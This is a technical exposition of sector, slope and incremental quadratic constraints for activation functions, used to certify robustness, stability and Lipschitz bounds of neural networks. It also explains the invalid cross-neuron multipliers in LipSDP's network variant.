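# Sector, Slope and Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Network Activation Functions

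## How quadratic inequalities stand in for an activation function

A quadratic constraint on an activation function is a degree-two inequality in the function's input and output that holds at every point on its graph. Researchers use these inequalities to prove properties of neural networks, for instance that no small change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it, or that a machine with a neural controller stays stable. The technique comes from control theory, where nonlinear actuators made similar proofs difficult in the 1940s.

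Each layer of a feedforward neural network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives the pre-activation v = Wx + b. The layer then applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, to each entry of v separately, which gives the post-activation w = φ(v). One such entry with its function is a neuron. Common choices of φ are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(v, 0); the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(v); and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

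### Why the activation function blocks a proof

Without φ, the layers would collapse into a single affine map, whose largest output over a box of inputs is easy to compute exactly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, considered an attacker who may shift every pixel of an image by at most ε. The classifier is safe at that image if no permitted shift raises a wrong class's score above the right one's, so a proof has to bound the maximum of the wrong class's score minus the right one's. The ReLU equations make this maximisation non-convex. Testing many shifts cannot prove safety, since the worst shift may be untested.

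Exact verification methods scale badly because each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas note in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) that checking whether a network maps a whole set of inputs into a safe region is NP-hard in general. Their *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) reports that an exact mixed-integer solver took an average of 0.04 seconds on small random networks with one hidden layer and 26 seconds on those with two. It lists no exact value for three or more layers.

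Quadratic constraint methods replace the equation w = φ(v) with some quadratic inequalities that it implies. The post-activation w can then be any value that satisfies these inequalities. If every such value meets the specification, then the true value φ(v) does too, because it also satisfies the inequalities.

### Sector bounds and slope restrictions

The oldest such inequality is the sector bound. A function with φ(0) = 0 lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines w = αv and w = βv, that is, if for every v

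(w − αv)(w − βv) ≤ 0.

A product of two factors is non-positive exactly when the factors have opposite signs or at least one is zero, so the single inequality covers both positive and negative v.

The sector [0, 1] consists of the two opposite wedges between the lines w = 0 and w = v, which cross at the origin and give the region the shape of a bow tie. At v = 1 the sector permits every w from 0 to 1, at v = −1 it permits every w from −1 to 0, and at v = 0 it permits only w = 0. The tanh curve runs through the interior of this region, and the ReLU runs along its upper edge. The other permitted points are slack. For example, at v = −1 a ReLU outputs 0, but the constraint also permits −1, which no ReLU produces.

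To hand this to a solver one needs it as a matrix. Multiplying out gives w² − (α + β)vw + αβv² ≤ 0, and a factor of −2, which avoids fractions and turns the inequality round, gives

−2αβv² + 2(α + β)vw − 2w² ≥ 0.

The coefficients of v² and w² go on the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix, and half the coefficient of vw goes in each off-diagonal entry. With a semicolon between rows, the matrix is [−2αβ, α + β; α + β, −2], and the constraint is that its quadratic form in (v, w) is non-negative. For the sector [0, 1], the matrix is [0, 1; 1, −2].

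A slope restriction applies the same inequality to the differences Δv and Δw between the coordinates of two points on the graph. The function is slope-restricted in [α, β] if (Δw − αΔv)(Δw − βΔv) ≤ 0 for every pair of points. Dividing by Δv² shows that every chord then has a slope between α and β. The matrix is the same as before, but the vector multiplying it is now (Δv, Δw).

Neither condition implies the other. A slope-restricted function that passes through the origin also satisfies the sector bound, since the origin can serve as one of the two points in the slope condition. But a function can satisfy the sector bound and violate the slope bound. For example, a function that equals v up to v = 1 and then drops linearly to 0 at v = 1.1 stays in the sector [0, 1] for those inputs, although its slope on the way down is −10. The sigmoid is slope-restricted in [0, 1] but lies in no sector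 with finite α and β, because every such sector requires w = 0 at v = 0, where the sigmoid equals 1/2.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) defines "sector-bounded" in a footnote by the chord condition, which is the slope restriction, and under that definition lists the sigmoid as [0, 1]-sector-bounded. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also uses "activation sector" for an interval that limits slopes. A reader who takes "sector" literally and writes the pointwise inequality for a sigmoid gets a false constraint, and any proof that relies on it is invalid. It is safer to check whether the formula contains one input (a sector bound) or two (a slope restriction).

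### The general form

Sector bounds are a special case of pointwise quadratic constraints (QCs), which restrict the values that a single network input produces. Slope restrictions are a special case of incremental QCs, which restrict the differences between the values that two inputs produce.

| Constraint | Scalar inequality | Matrix | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bound | (w − αv)(w − βv) ≤ 0 | [−2αβ, α+β; α+β, −2] | (v, w) |
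| Slope restriction | (Δw − αΔv)(Δw − βΔv) ≤ 0 | [−2αβ, α+β; α+β, −2] | (Δv, Δw) |
| Pointwise QC, no constant | av² + 2bvw + cw² ≥ 0 | [a, b; b, c] | (v, w) |
| Pointwise QC with constant | av² + 2bvw + cw² + 2dv + 2ew + f ≥ 0 | [a, b, d; b, c, e; d, e, f] | (v, w, 1) |
| Incremental QC | aΔv² + 2bΔvΔw + cΔw² ≥ 0 | [a, b; b, c] | (Δv, Δw) |

Fazlyab and colleagues added the constant 1 in the fourth row, a small departure from the usual definition in robust control, so that the constraints could also include linear facts such as w ≥ 0 for a ReLU. The constant also lets them include the range of the tanh, −1 ≤ w ≤ 1, as 1 − w² ≥ 0. The sector [0, 1] alone does not enforce this range, since it accepts w = 100 at v = 100. The constant is also used to represent the biases, because v = Wx + b is linear in (x, 1) but not in x. Incremental constraints don't need the constant for biases. As Pauli,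 Funcke and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, the biases cancel when one subtracts one input's values from the other's, leaving Δv = WΔx in the first layer.

Either kind of constraint may hold for all real inputs or only on a stated region. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) includes this choice in its definition of an incremental constraint by taking the two points from two given sets.

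A layer has many neurons, each with its own inequality. Give neuron i a non-negative weight λᵢ and add them up. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the weights, and v and w now vectors, the sum is the quadratic form of the block matrix

[−2αβΛ, (α + β)Λ; (α + β)Λ, −2Λ]

in (v, w), and it is non-negative whenever each neuron satisfies its own constraint. The incremental version, with (Δv, Δw), is the form that Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, use for recurrent networks; they call the whole matrix an incremental multiplier matrix. Pauli and colleagues write its negative and reverse the inequality, a difference to watch for when copying a formula from one paper into another.

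Λ must be diagonal when only separate sector bounds are known, because an off-diagonal entry imposes a relation between two neurons that those bounds do not imply. For example, suppose two neurons receive inputs 1 and 1.1 and output 1 and 0. Each input-output pair lies in the sector [0, 1], but their difference lies outside it because the input rises by 0.1 while the output falls by 1. Xue and colleagues therefore keep the matrix diagonal and cite a counterexample against the fuller matrix in the original work.

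### Adding the constraints into one proof

Let z contain the network's input, its post-activations and the constant 1. To prove that q₀(z) ≤ 0 whenever the known constraints q₁(z) ≥ 0, q₂(z) ≥ 0, … hold, it is enough to find non-negative weights λ₁, λ₂, …, called multipliers, such that q₀(z) + λ₁q₁(z) + λ₂q₂(z) + … ≤ 0 for every z, whether or not the constraints hold. Wherever they do hold, the added terms are non-negative, so q₀(z) must be non-positive. Control theorists call this the S-procedure. An equality constraint can have a multiplier of either sign, because its term is zero wherever the constraint holds. Each q is the quadratic form of a matrix, so the condition is that a weighted sum of matrices is negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never positive. The multipliers enter that sum linearly, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising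 a linear objective, such as the bound to be proved, subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which good solvers exist.

One neuron is enough to see it work. Let the constraint be the sector [0, 1], in the form 2vw − 2w² ≥ 0, and let the claim be that the output is never larger in size than the input, w² − v² ≤ 0. The weighted sum is

w² − v² + λ(2vw − 2w²),

with matrix [−1, λ; λ, 1 − 2λ]. Its determinant is −(λ − 1)², and a negative semidefinite 2×2 matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so λ = 1 is the only candidate. With λ = 1 the sum is −(v − w)², which is plainly never positive, and the claim follows. Note that the bow tie itself is not a convex set. That does no harm, because the solver searches over λ and not over points of the bow tie.

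For a network with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues add three matrices: one for the set of inputs, one for the activations and one for the property. The input set also needs a quadratic description. An interval from l to u, for example, becomes (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. Rewriting every v in terms of x and the previous layer's w brings in the weights and biases. A deeper network gives a matrix of the same kind with a row for every neuron, and its size makes the LMI slow to solve. Xue and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the large LMI into an equivalent collection of smaller ones.

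The argument uses only the constraints on φ, not φ itself, so a feasible LMI proves the property for every function that satisfies them. Gokhale and colleagues call this "absolute", after the absolute stability of older control theory. Under their condition, a system is contracting for every nonlinearity in the class, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially.

A constraint is sound if the true function never violates it. Sound constraints never certify an unsafe network, but they can fail to certify a safe one because they also admit other functions. A bound that is looser than the truth is called conservative. For example, φ(v) = v/2 satisfies the sector [0, 1], and its output is at most half its input in size, but no multiplier can prove a factor below 1 from that sector, because the line w = v also satisfies it. The narrower sector [0, 1/2] proves the correct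 factor of 1/2. Admitting other functions is the only source of conservatism when there is a single constraint that some point satisfies strictly. With several constraints, the S-procedure may add more, since suitable multipliers need not exist even when the constraints imply the property.

So if the search fails, the network may be unsafe, or the constraints may describe too large a class of functions. Gokhale and colleagues give a clear example of the second problem. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all have slopes in [0, 1], but some analyses assume only that the slope lies in [−1, 1], which ignores the fact that these functions never decrease. For each type of recurrent network they study, every weight matrix that passes the test with [−1, 1] also passes with [0, 1].

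### From Lur'e's problem to neural networks

Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, trace the history of linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) from Lyapunov's stability theory of about 1890. The present subject enters in the 1940s, when Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union asked when a control system with a nonlinearity in its actuator is stable. Their criteria had the form of LMIs, which they solved by hand, so they could treat only second- and third-order systems. Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman turned the conditions into graphical tests in the early 1960s. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, studied a linear element in feedback with a nonlinear one, and the subtitle of the paper's second part already uses the term "sector nonlinearities". The graphical tests did not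 extend usefully to systems with more than one nonlinearity, so they would not have worked for a neural network with hundreds. Convex optimisation removed that limit in the 1980s, and interior-point methods for LMIs followed from 1988.

Megretski and Rantzer gathered these results into one framework, first in a 1995 report and then in a journal paper, *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997). They separate a system into a linear part and a "troublemaking" part, describe the latter by as many quadratic constraints as they can verify, and search for the constraints' weights by solving an LMI. (The I in their abbreviation IQC stands for "integral", not "incremental", because each constraint integrates over a whole signal.) An example in the 1995 report shows how much the choice of constraints matters. A linear system is in feedback, with gain k, through a saturation, the function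 that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The sector [0, 1] constraint, with matrix [0, 1; 1, −2], proves stability for k below about 8.12. Popov's criterion raises this to 8.90. A further family of constraints, due to Zames and Falb, uses the fact that the saturation is monotone and odd, and proves stability for every positive k, so the limit of 8.12 came from the first constraint and not from the system.

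Raghunathan and colleagues brought this approach to neural networks in 2018. They replaced each ReLU with one quadratic equation and two linear inequalities that together describe it exactly, then relaxed the resulting problem to a semidefinite program (SDP). For a single ReLU, their relaxation is looser than the usual linear-programming one, but with several neurons it is tighter because it retains products between neurons, which a linear program cannot express. A year later, Fazlyab and colleagues used multipliers from robust control to extend the approach to tanh, sigmoid and other activations. They also compared upper bounds on the output of random ReLU networks. With two hidden layers, the true maximum averaged 2.04, while their method gave 2.52, that of Raghunathan and colleagues 2.74, and linear programming 7.62. With five layers, the three bounds were 219, 266 and 3,005, and no exact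 value was available for comparison. Quadratic constraints evidently slow the growth of the error with depth, but computing the bounds takes minutes, while the linear program takes almost no time. Work on neural controllers still uses this approach. For example, *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) replaces the tanh functions of a controller with sector bounds.

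### The order of work

Applying the method to a particular network takes six steps, and a mistake in an early one spoils those after it.

1. State the property as a quadratic inequality. "This output never exceeds 5" concerns one input at a time. A bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, concerns two.
2. Choose pointwise or incremental constraints to match.
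3. Derive α and β for the activation function, together with any other inequality its graph satisfies, such as w ≥ 0 for the ReLU.
4. Centre the bounds. A sector has its corner at the origin, so if φ(0) is not 0, or if biases move the operating point elsewhere, measure v and w from a point that lies on the graph.
5. Decide the range. A global constraint holds for every real v. A local one holds on a stated interval and is often much tighter, but the proof must then also show that v stays inside that interval.
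6. Check the result. Evaluate the inequality on a dense grid of v, or of pairs for an incremental constraint, before giving it to a solver. A single violation shows that the constraint is unsound; a clean grid catches slips of sign and algebra, but only the derivation proves that the inequality holds between the grid points.

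## Choosing constraints on one input or on pairs of inputs

The choice between pointwise and incremental constraints depends on the property to be proved. With the wrong kind, usually no proof exists, but mixing the two can also produce a false proof, as happened in 2019 with a well-known method for Lipschitz bounds.

| Property | What it compares | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs stay inside a given set | One input with a fixed limit | Pointwise, with the constant 1 |
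| A known equilibrium is stable | One trajectory with a fixed point | Pointwise, measured from the equilibrium |
| Lipschitz bound | Any two inputs | Incremental |
| Contraction | Any two trajectories | Incremental |

### Matching the constraint to the property

The function φ(v) = v(1 + sin 10v)/2 shows why a sector bound cannot give a Lipschitz bound. The factor (1 + sin 10v)/2 stays between 0 and 1, so φ(v) lies between 0 and v, and φ is in the sector [0, 1]. Its slope is (1 + sin 10v)/2 + 5v cos 10v, which is unbounded as v grows. Any proof that uses only the sector [0, 1] also applies to this function, so it cannot establish a finite Lipschitz constant even for a single neuron.

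Incremental constraints, by contrast, cannot bound the output on their own. Adding 1,000 to an activation function φ changes none of its differences, so φ and φ + 1,000 satisfy the same incremental constraints. Evaluating the network f at one input x₀ supplies the missing information. A Lipschitz constant L then gives ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖. This bound is sound but often loose, because L has to cover the pair of inputs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs.

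The stability of a known equilibrium, a state in which the system stays at rest, can be analyzed with a constraint on a single point. The analysis compares two points, but the equilibrium is fixed, so its values can be subtracted from v and w. *Robust Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Differential IQC* (2019) notes that a conventional integral quadratic constraint refers to one preferred equilibrium and so does not apply directly to contraction.

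Contraction is a stronger property than stability. Suppose the next state of a system is 0.9φ(x), with the oscillating φ above. Since |φ(x)| ≤ |x|, every trajectory shrinks by at least a tenth at each step and tends to 0. But near x = 2π the slope of φ is about 32, so two trajectories that start there 0.001 apart are about 0.029 apart one step later. This does not happen in linear systems, whose gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size, is the same for single signals and for differences between signals. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) notes that the two gains can differ for nonlinear systems. Systems that are stable but not contracting also arise in ordinary control design. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) combines a controller with an observer, which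 estimates the state from measurements, and proves that the whole loop has a globally exponentially stable equilibrium even when it is not contracting.

Incremental constraints are the better choice if the equilibrium is unknown or moves with a command signal. A time-invariant system that contracts at a fixed rate has exactly one equilibrium, so proving contraction also proves that the equilibrium exists.

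Contraction is sometimes no harder to prove than stability. For a recurrent network whose next state is Ax + Bφ(Hx), Gokhale and colleagues test contraction with an LMI in two unknowns: a matrix P that defines the distance between states, and a diagonal matrix of multipliers for the slope constraints. Suppose the equilibrium is at 0 and the sector and slope intervals are the same, as they are for ReLU and tanh. Then the LMI for stability with sector bounds contains the same matrices, so any network that passes one test passes the other. Only the vector that multiplies the matrices changes, from differences between values to the values themselves. Pointwise constraints become more powerful only when they include something that the incremental ones lack, such as a narrower interval, the constant 1 or a relation between neurons.

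### How sector and slope bounds are related

A slope restriction is a sector bound around every point of the graph. To see this, fix one end of the chord at a point (v₀, w₀) on the graph and let the other end (v, w) move. The slope restriction then reads

(w − w₀ − α(v − v₀))(w − w₀ − β(v − v₀)) ≤ 0,

which is the sector [α, β] with its corner at (v₀, w₀) instead of the origin. If φ(0) = 0, the choice v₀ = w₀ = 0 gives the ordinary sector bound. Conversely, if the shifted bound holds for every v₀, then every chord has a slope between α and β. The ordinary sector bound is the single case v₀ = 0, which is why the oscillating function could satisfy it and still be arbitrarily steep elsewhere.

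The slope interval for chords from one fixed point can be narrower than the interval for all chords. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input v equals 1 at the equilibrium and stays between −1 and 3. Chords from the point (1, 1) to the rest of the graph have slopes between 1/2 and 1, while chords between arbitrary points have slopes between 0 and 1. The interval [1/2, 1] is valid for proving that the equilibrium is stable, but proving contraction requires the interval for all chords, [0, 1].

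The same difference makes it unsafe to reuse a sector's bounds in an incremental constraint. For example, GELU lies in the sector [0, 1], but its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13.

For a differentiable φ, the bounds on the derivative give the slope interval, because by the mean value theorem the slope of any chord equals the derivative at some point between its ends. Similarly, for whole systems, *Robust Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Differential IQC* shows that a constraint on infinitesimal differences is equivalent to the incremental constraint, under a mild assumption on the multiplier.

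### What taking differences discards

An incremental constraint contains Δv and Δw but not v, so it gives no information about where the two inputs lie. If a ReLU's input rises by 1, its output rises by 1 when both values of v are positive, by 0 when both are negative, and by an amount in between when v crosses zero. The slope constraint permits all of these increases wherever the inputs lie, so it does not indicate which neurons are active (v > 0). The biases are also absent, because they cancel in Δv.

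A network with two neurons shows how much this can cost. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(b − x).

With b = 1, both neurons are active for x between 0 and 1, and f has slope 2 there. With b = 0, at most one is active at a time, f(x) = x, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The differences are Δv₁ = Δx and Δv₂ = −Δx in both networks, so incremental constraints give both the same bound. That bound cannot be below 2, because it must hold for b = 1. For b = 0, it is twice the Lipschitz constant.

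The alternative is to keep both copies of the network. The program then has variables for v and w at the first input and v′ and w′ at the second, and it can apply every pointwise constraint to each copy as well as the slope constraints between them. In the example with b = 0, write r for w₁ − w₂ − x, the amount by which f(x) differs from x. Expanding the brackets confirms that

r² = w₁(w₁ − x) + w₂(w₂ + x) − (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) − w₁w₂.

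The first two terms are zero because a ReLU's output is either 0 or its input, which is x for one neuron and −x for the other. The last two terms are products of non-negative factors, because a ReLU's output is never below 0 or below its input. So r² ≤ 0, which means r = 0 and f(x) = x. All four terms are quadratic constraints at a single input, and the two-copy program can use them to prove any Lipschitz bound above 1.

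The disadvantage is a larger matrix. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, analyse a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. Since v is an affine function of the previous layer, an incremental LMI needs one row for each input and each hidden neuron, or 984 in total. An LMI with two copies of these rows and one row for the constant 1 needs 1,969. The larger matrix has about four times as many entries. The solver has to factorise a matrix of this size repeatedly, and each factorisation takes about eight times as long if the matrix is dense.

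### The invalid cross-neuron constraint

Neurons that share one activation function satisfy a further pointwise constraint. At a single network input, (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) are two points on the same graph. If φ is slope-restricted in [0, 1], the chord between them gives

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

*Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) proves a related inequality for any non-decreasing function applied to several signals, starting from (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0. According to the paper, the result need not hold when the signals pass through different functions, and the multipliers must then be diagonal.

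The constraint is useful where it applies. For a ReLU layer with n neurons, *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) includes it among the valid multipliers, in a matrix whose 2n + 1 rows correspond to the constant 1, v and w. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) develops a new constraint for ReLUs that repeat across a recurrent network. The resulting performance bounds are less conservative than those obtained with the Zames–Falb multipliers for slope-restricted functions.

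It is tempting to write the same inequality for differences between two inputs:

(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0.

The inequality (Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0 does not always hold for changes in the inputs v and outputs w of two ReLU neurons. If v₁ goes from 0 to 1 while v₂ goes from −2 to −1, then Δv₁ = Δv₂ = 1, but Δw₁ = 1 and Δw₂ = 0, so the left side is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. Adding the separate slope constraints of the two neurons leaves the total at −1, since ΔvΔw − Δw² is zero for both.

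Two neurons at two inputs give four points on the activation function's graph, and each of the six chords between these points has a slope in [0, 1]. The false inequality concerns the difference between two chords, (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is vertical, rather than any single chord. A program that keeps both copies of the network can soundly impose the slope constraint on all six chords.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) relies on the false inequality for LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network. Lemma 1 of the paper allows a multiplier matrix T with a non-negative weight for each neuron and another for each pair of neurons. Its proof starts from a correct lemma about a single input. That lemma requires φ(0) = 0 and the same φ in every neuron. The proof then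 replaces φ with the shifted function δ ↦ φ(v + δ) − φ(v), which is zero at δ = 0 and has the same slope bounds. But the shifted function depends on v, and v differs between neurons. In the example, the first neuron's shifted function is max(δ, 0) and the second's is max(δ − 2, 0), so the lemma does not apply. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) gives this explanation.

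Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a counterexample. Because of the false inequality, the LMI can accept every positive number as a Lipschitz bound. This happens for the ReLU network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2),

which rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 2 and is constant elsewhere. To prove a Lipschitz bound √ρ, one looks for multipliers that make (Δf)² − ρΔx² plus the weighted constraints non-positive. Here Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δx, so the left side of the false inequality reduces to −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)², which is −(Δf)². With weight 1 it cancels (Δf)² and leaves −ρΔx², which is non-positive even for ρ = 0. The program would "prove" that f is constant. With only the two separate slope constraints, the best bound is 1, which is correct.

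The error invalidates one of LipSDP's three variants, the "network" variant, which couples pairs of neurons and can therefore give a result below the true Lipschitz constant. The "neuron" variant, with one weight per neuron, and the "layer" variant, with one per layer, both use a diagonal T and remain sound. The paper had presented the network variant as the most accurate, partly because its bounds almost coincided with a lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. That agreement is weak evidence, because in the example above the product and the coupled bound are both 0 while the true constant is 1. The paper's comparison with other methods on trained digit classifiers used the neuron and layer variants, so the error does not affect it.

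Before the correction was widely known, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) repeated the mistake in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. They coupled each neuron with up to τ neighbours and reported bounds that tightened quickly as τ grew. In a footnote added after publication, they accept that, in general, only τ = 0, the diagonal case, certifies the Lipschitz constant. Their technique for splitting the large LMI into smaller ones is unaffected. Later methods start from diagonal multipliers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) build a faster layer-by-layer method on the neuron and layer variants in *ECLipsE*, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* cites the counterexamples as its reason for using a diagonal T.

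The restriction applies to functions that act on each neuron separately. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) uses off-diagonal incremental terms for GroupSort, which sorts the values within each group of neurons. Sorting preserves a group's sum, so for any two network inputs, the changes in the group's outputs have the same sum as the changes in its inputs. This gives a relation between neurons that applies directly to differences. Because the cross-neuron chord constraint relates values instead, *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) permits its multipliers in proofs that signals stay bounded but not in proofs of contraction.

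### Certifying an incremental constraint for a whole network

Hashemi and colleagues treat the entire network as one function f and certify an incremental constraint on it. The user chooses a set of inputs and a symmetric matrix Q_f, and the method tries to prove that the quadratic form of Q_f in (Δx, Δf) is non-negative for every two inputs in the set. If Q_f has L²I and −I on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the constraint is L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0, which means that f is Lipschitz on that set with constant L. Other choices of Q_f express one-sided Lipschitz bounds, invertibility or contraction.

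The proof has four steps.

1. Starting from a box of inputs, compute an interval that contains each neuron's pre-activation. The method goes through the layers in order and encloses each activation function between two straight lines on its interval.
2. Find slope bounds on that interval. For a smooth φ these are the smallest and largest values of its derivative. A ReLU gets [1, 1] if its interval is entirely positive, [0, 0] if it is entirely negative and [0, 1] otherwise.
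3. Form the slope constraint of each layer with one multiplier per neuron. If the two slope bounds of a ReLU are equal, its constraint is an equality and the multiplier may have either sign.
4. Search for multipliers such that the sum of all the layer constraints, minus the quadratic form of Q_f, is non-positive for every possible vector of differences.

If such multipliers exist, the claim about Q_f holds by the S-procedure. The biases do not appear explicitly in the LMI of step 4 and enter only through the intervals of step 1. These intervals recover some of the information lost by taking differences, without requiring a second copy of the network. The error in the 2019 lemma does not arise here because the multipliers are diagonal.

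On the digit classifier, restricting the inputs in this way reduced the Lipschitz bound from 14.38 to 6.75. For one test image, the per-pixel change guaranteed not to alter the label rose from 0.028 to 0.059. The smaller bound holds only for inputs within that distance of the image, so the distance was found by searching for the value at which the bound and the guarantee agree.

They also applied the method to a controller with 64 hidden ReLU neurons, trained to imitate one that plans several steps ahead. The system's next state is Ax + Bf(x), and its equilibrium is at 0. They found an ellipse around the equilibrium that no trajectory leaves. Their stability condition contains a misprint: the upper right block of the matrix is printed as PB, but expanding (AΔx + BΔf)ᵀP(AΔx + BΔf) gives AᵀPB.

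This second application uses slope bounds that cover all pairs of states in a box around the equilibrium, so a successful LMI shows that no two of these states move apart in one step, in the distance defined by P. Certifying the ellipse only requires comparing each state with the equilibrium, and sector bounds measured from the equilibrium are sufficient for that. For a neuron such as the one with slopes in [1/2, 1], these sector bounds are narrower than the slope bounds, so they might certify a larger ellipse.

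## Turning slope bounds into a Lipschitz bound

Fazlyab and colleagues show, in the paper that introduced LipSDP, that if a classifier has Lipschitz bound L and its top score exceeds every other score by at least m, then no change to the input of Euclidean length below m/(√2 L) alters the label. Halving L doubles this guaranteed distance. If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, the guaranteed change per pixel is smaller than this distance by a factor of √n for n pixels, which is 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

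Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact algorithms, all of which take exponential time. The easiest upper bound to compute is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This bound is valid for activation functions with slopes in [0, 1], because they never increase the distance between two inputs. It is usually loose, because it is computed as if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the bounds from semidefinite programming as much tighter.

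### One hidden layer

Take a network f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ whose activation function φ has slopes in [0, 1]. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the biases cancel, which leaves Δv = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δw. Each hidden neuron i satisfies the slope constraint

Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply each constraint by a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the sum is ΔwᵀΛ(W₀Δx − Δw) ≥ 0. The claim to prove is ‖W₁Δw‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², which makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound. By the S-procedure it is enough that

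‖W₁Δw‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + ΔwᵀΛ(W₀Δx − Δw) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δw, including pairs that no network produces. The left side is a quadratic form in (Δx, Δw), so the condition is the LMI

[−ρI, ½W₀ᵀΛ; ½ΛW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − Λ] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. Both ρ and Λ enter linearly. Minimising ρ subject to this LMI is therefore an SDP, and it gives the best bound that the separate slope constraints can prove by this method. Fazlyab and colleagues write the LMI with a matrix T in place of Λ/2, so a multiplier of 2 here is a 1 in their notation.

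The SDP never gives a worse bound than the product of norms. To see this, set every λᵢ to 2‖W₁‖² and use the identity

2Δwᵀ(Δv − Δw) = ‖Δv‖² − ‖Δw‖² − ‖Δv − Δw‖².

Then ‖W₁Δw‖² − ‖W₁‖²‖Δw‖² is non-positive, so the whole expression is at most ‖W₁‖²‖W₀Δx‖² − ρ‖Δx‖². This is non-positive for ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₀‖², the square of the norm product. Optimizing over the multipliers therefore gives a Lipschitz bound no larger than the norm product.

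Λ must be diagonal here because the cross-neuron terms in the original paper are invalid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still refers to the original lemma for the set of permitted multipliers, so readers can pick up the error there.

### Deeper networks and other slope intervals

A second hidden layer adds its own slope constraints, with multipliers Λ₂ and Δv₂ = W₁Δw₁, where the subscripts now number the layers. The output weights become W₂, and the LMI is

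[−ρI, ½W₀ᵀΛ₁, 0; ½Λ₁W₀, −Λ₁, ½W₁ᵀΛ₂; 0, ½Λ₂W₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − Λ₂] ⪯ 0.

Each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks in the same pattern. Only neighbouring layers share a non-zero block, because each layer's input depends only on the layer before it. The proof that the SDP is at least as good as the norm product also works for deeper networks. If each layer's multiplier is twice the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices, the terms cancel from one layer to the next.

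For a general slope interval [α, β], the constraint on one neuron is −αβΔv² + (α + β)ΔvΔw − Δw² ≥ 0. This changes two of the three distinct blocks in the LMI for one hidden layer.

| Block | Slopes in [0, 1] | Slopes in [α, β] |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | −ρI | −ρI − αβW₀ᵀΛW₀ |
| Input with hidden layer | ½W₀ᵀΛ | ½(α + β)W₀ᵀΛ |
| Hidden layer with itself | W₁ᵀW₁ − Λ | W₁ᵀW₁ − Λ |

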